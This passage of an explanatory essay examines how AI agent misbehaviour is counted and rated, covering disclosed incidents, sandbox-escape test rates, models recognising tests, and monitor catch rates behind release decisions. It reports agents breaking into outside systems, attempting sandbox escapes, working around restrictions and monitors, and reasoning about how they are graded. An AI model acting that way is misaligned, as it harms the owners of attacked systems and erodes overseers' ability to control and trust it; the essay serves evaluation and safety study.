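Such a list proves that the behaviour can happen and gives a minimum for how often it has. It can't give a rate, because OpenAI has not said how many agent runs the 19 incidents came from. It doesn't show a trend either. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later, so the months just before October may have fewer listed incidents only because OpenAI has not yet found or disclosed the others.

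Incidents also vary in size. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) describes one in which a model wrote improper instructions into 27 separate summaries of its own work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports another episode that involved roughly 17,000 posts. Counting each as one incident is reasonable if it had a single cause, but the total is then a poor measure of how much the agents did.

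Comparing developers by their lists of incidents is even less reliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. METR included every incident that the documents described in enough detail, so a company that writes more about its failures will appear to have more of them. The companies also use different definitions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers "unexpected or concerning model behavior", while Anthropic's best-known count includes only break-ins to other organisations' systems.

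Anthropic did publish how many records it searched. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 test runs. In each, the company had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million records of tests and training. The rate depends almost entirely on which records go in the denominator:

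| Denominator | Records | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Records with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All records searched by September | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

None of these figures is a rate per opportunity. Calculating one would require the number of runs in which a model had both instructions to attack something and a real internet connection, which Anthropic has not published. The 1 in 69 million figure is the least informative, despite being the most reassuring, because a break-in was probably impossible in most of those runs.

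OpenAI's figures, reported by IT Brief UK, cover tens of millions of runs over five months by coding agents that its own staff use. A monitoring system raised a moderate alert on about 1,000 runs and its most severe alert on none. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, although many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. The absence of severe alerts is good evidence only if the monitor can detect severe misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught everything employees had separately noticed, but both could have missed subtler misbehaviour.

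### Rates in test scenarios

After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation and made them a standard part of its pre-release testing. In one scenario, the model has to find hidden information that it can reach only by attacking something outside the permitted area. In another, it can finish a task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

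| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, first scenario | Runs with an attempted escape, sandbox scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These percentages are millions of times higher than the lowest rate in the previous table, but they don't contradict it. The two kinds of figure measure different parts of one product:

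harmful runs = (all runs) × (share of runs with dangerous conditions) × (chance of harm under those conditions)

The scenario tests estimate only the chance of harm under dangerous conditions. They probably overstate it, because an automated tester adapts each run to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, so nobody can use the 31% figure to predict how many incidents will occur.

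Scenario rates are still better than incident counts for comparing models, since every model faces the same kind of situation. The drop from 82% to about 30% is far too large to be chance with 150 runs. But a model with a lower rate can still cause more incidents if it meets dangerous conditions more often, just as the robot that drops fewer glasses per grasp can drop more in total if it needs more grasps.

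### When a model suspects a test

Both kinds of figure assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In tests of scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use.

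The usual worry is that a model will behave well because the conversation looks like a test, making the measured rate of bad behavior too low. Replays are one remedy, because everything before the last response comes from a real conversation.

Anthropic's incidents point to an error in the opposite direction. Two of the models attacked real systems while reasoning that they were in a simulation. In the first simulated scenario, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated, this time correctly, that something about the situation was fake. That test may therefore overstate the harm they would do if convinced it was real.

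Anthropic is not sure that the stated belief that the systems were simulated explains the behaviour. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 break-in to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Developers therefore can't simply discount harmful actions because the model says it is in a simulation.

### The units behind release decisions

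Developers do not always base release decisions on the measure that best predicts real use. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that its system cards and launch decisions currently used challenging prompts, which predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases. Such prompts are a poor guide to whether a common failure will become more or less frequent per message, but they are still worth running for rare but severe failures, which a random sample of conversations would miss.

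For the most serious risks, the unit is the harm from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

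That unit suits a weapon or an attack on a power grid, but not harm spread thinly over many conversations. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 1,000 deaths, one at a time, no single incident would come near the threshold. OpenAI tests for such harms separately, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

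The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also bases reporting on individual incidents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Stray posts on an abandoned website fit neither category well, even when there are thousands of them.

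The choice of unit mattered when OpenAI decided whether to restore internal access to a model built for long tasks. The company had paused access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions, and had built a monitor that could halt a session and alert the user. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, but not all of them. A rule that allowed no missed violations would have kept the model out of use. OpenAI also graded the missed actions by severity, judged them all to be low, and restored access.

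It makes sense to base that decision on severity if the replayed cases include the worst things the model might do. OpenAI already knew about these cases, so the result is a catch rate for familiar misbehaviour and doesn't show how the monitor would handle something new. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi praised the pause but objected to treating misalignment as a problem only when it disrupts a planned deployment. On that view, fewer incidents are welcome, but a model that will get around its restrictions whenever it can is still unsafe, even if a monitor stops it nearly every time.
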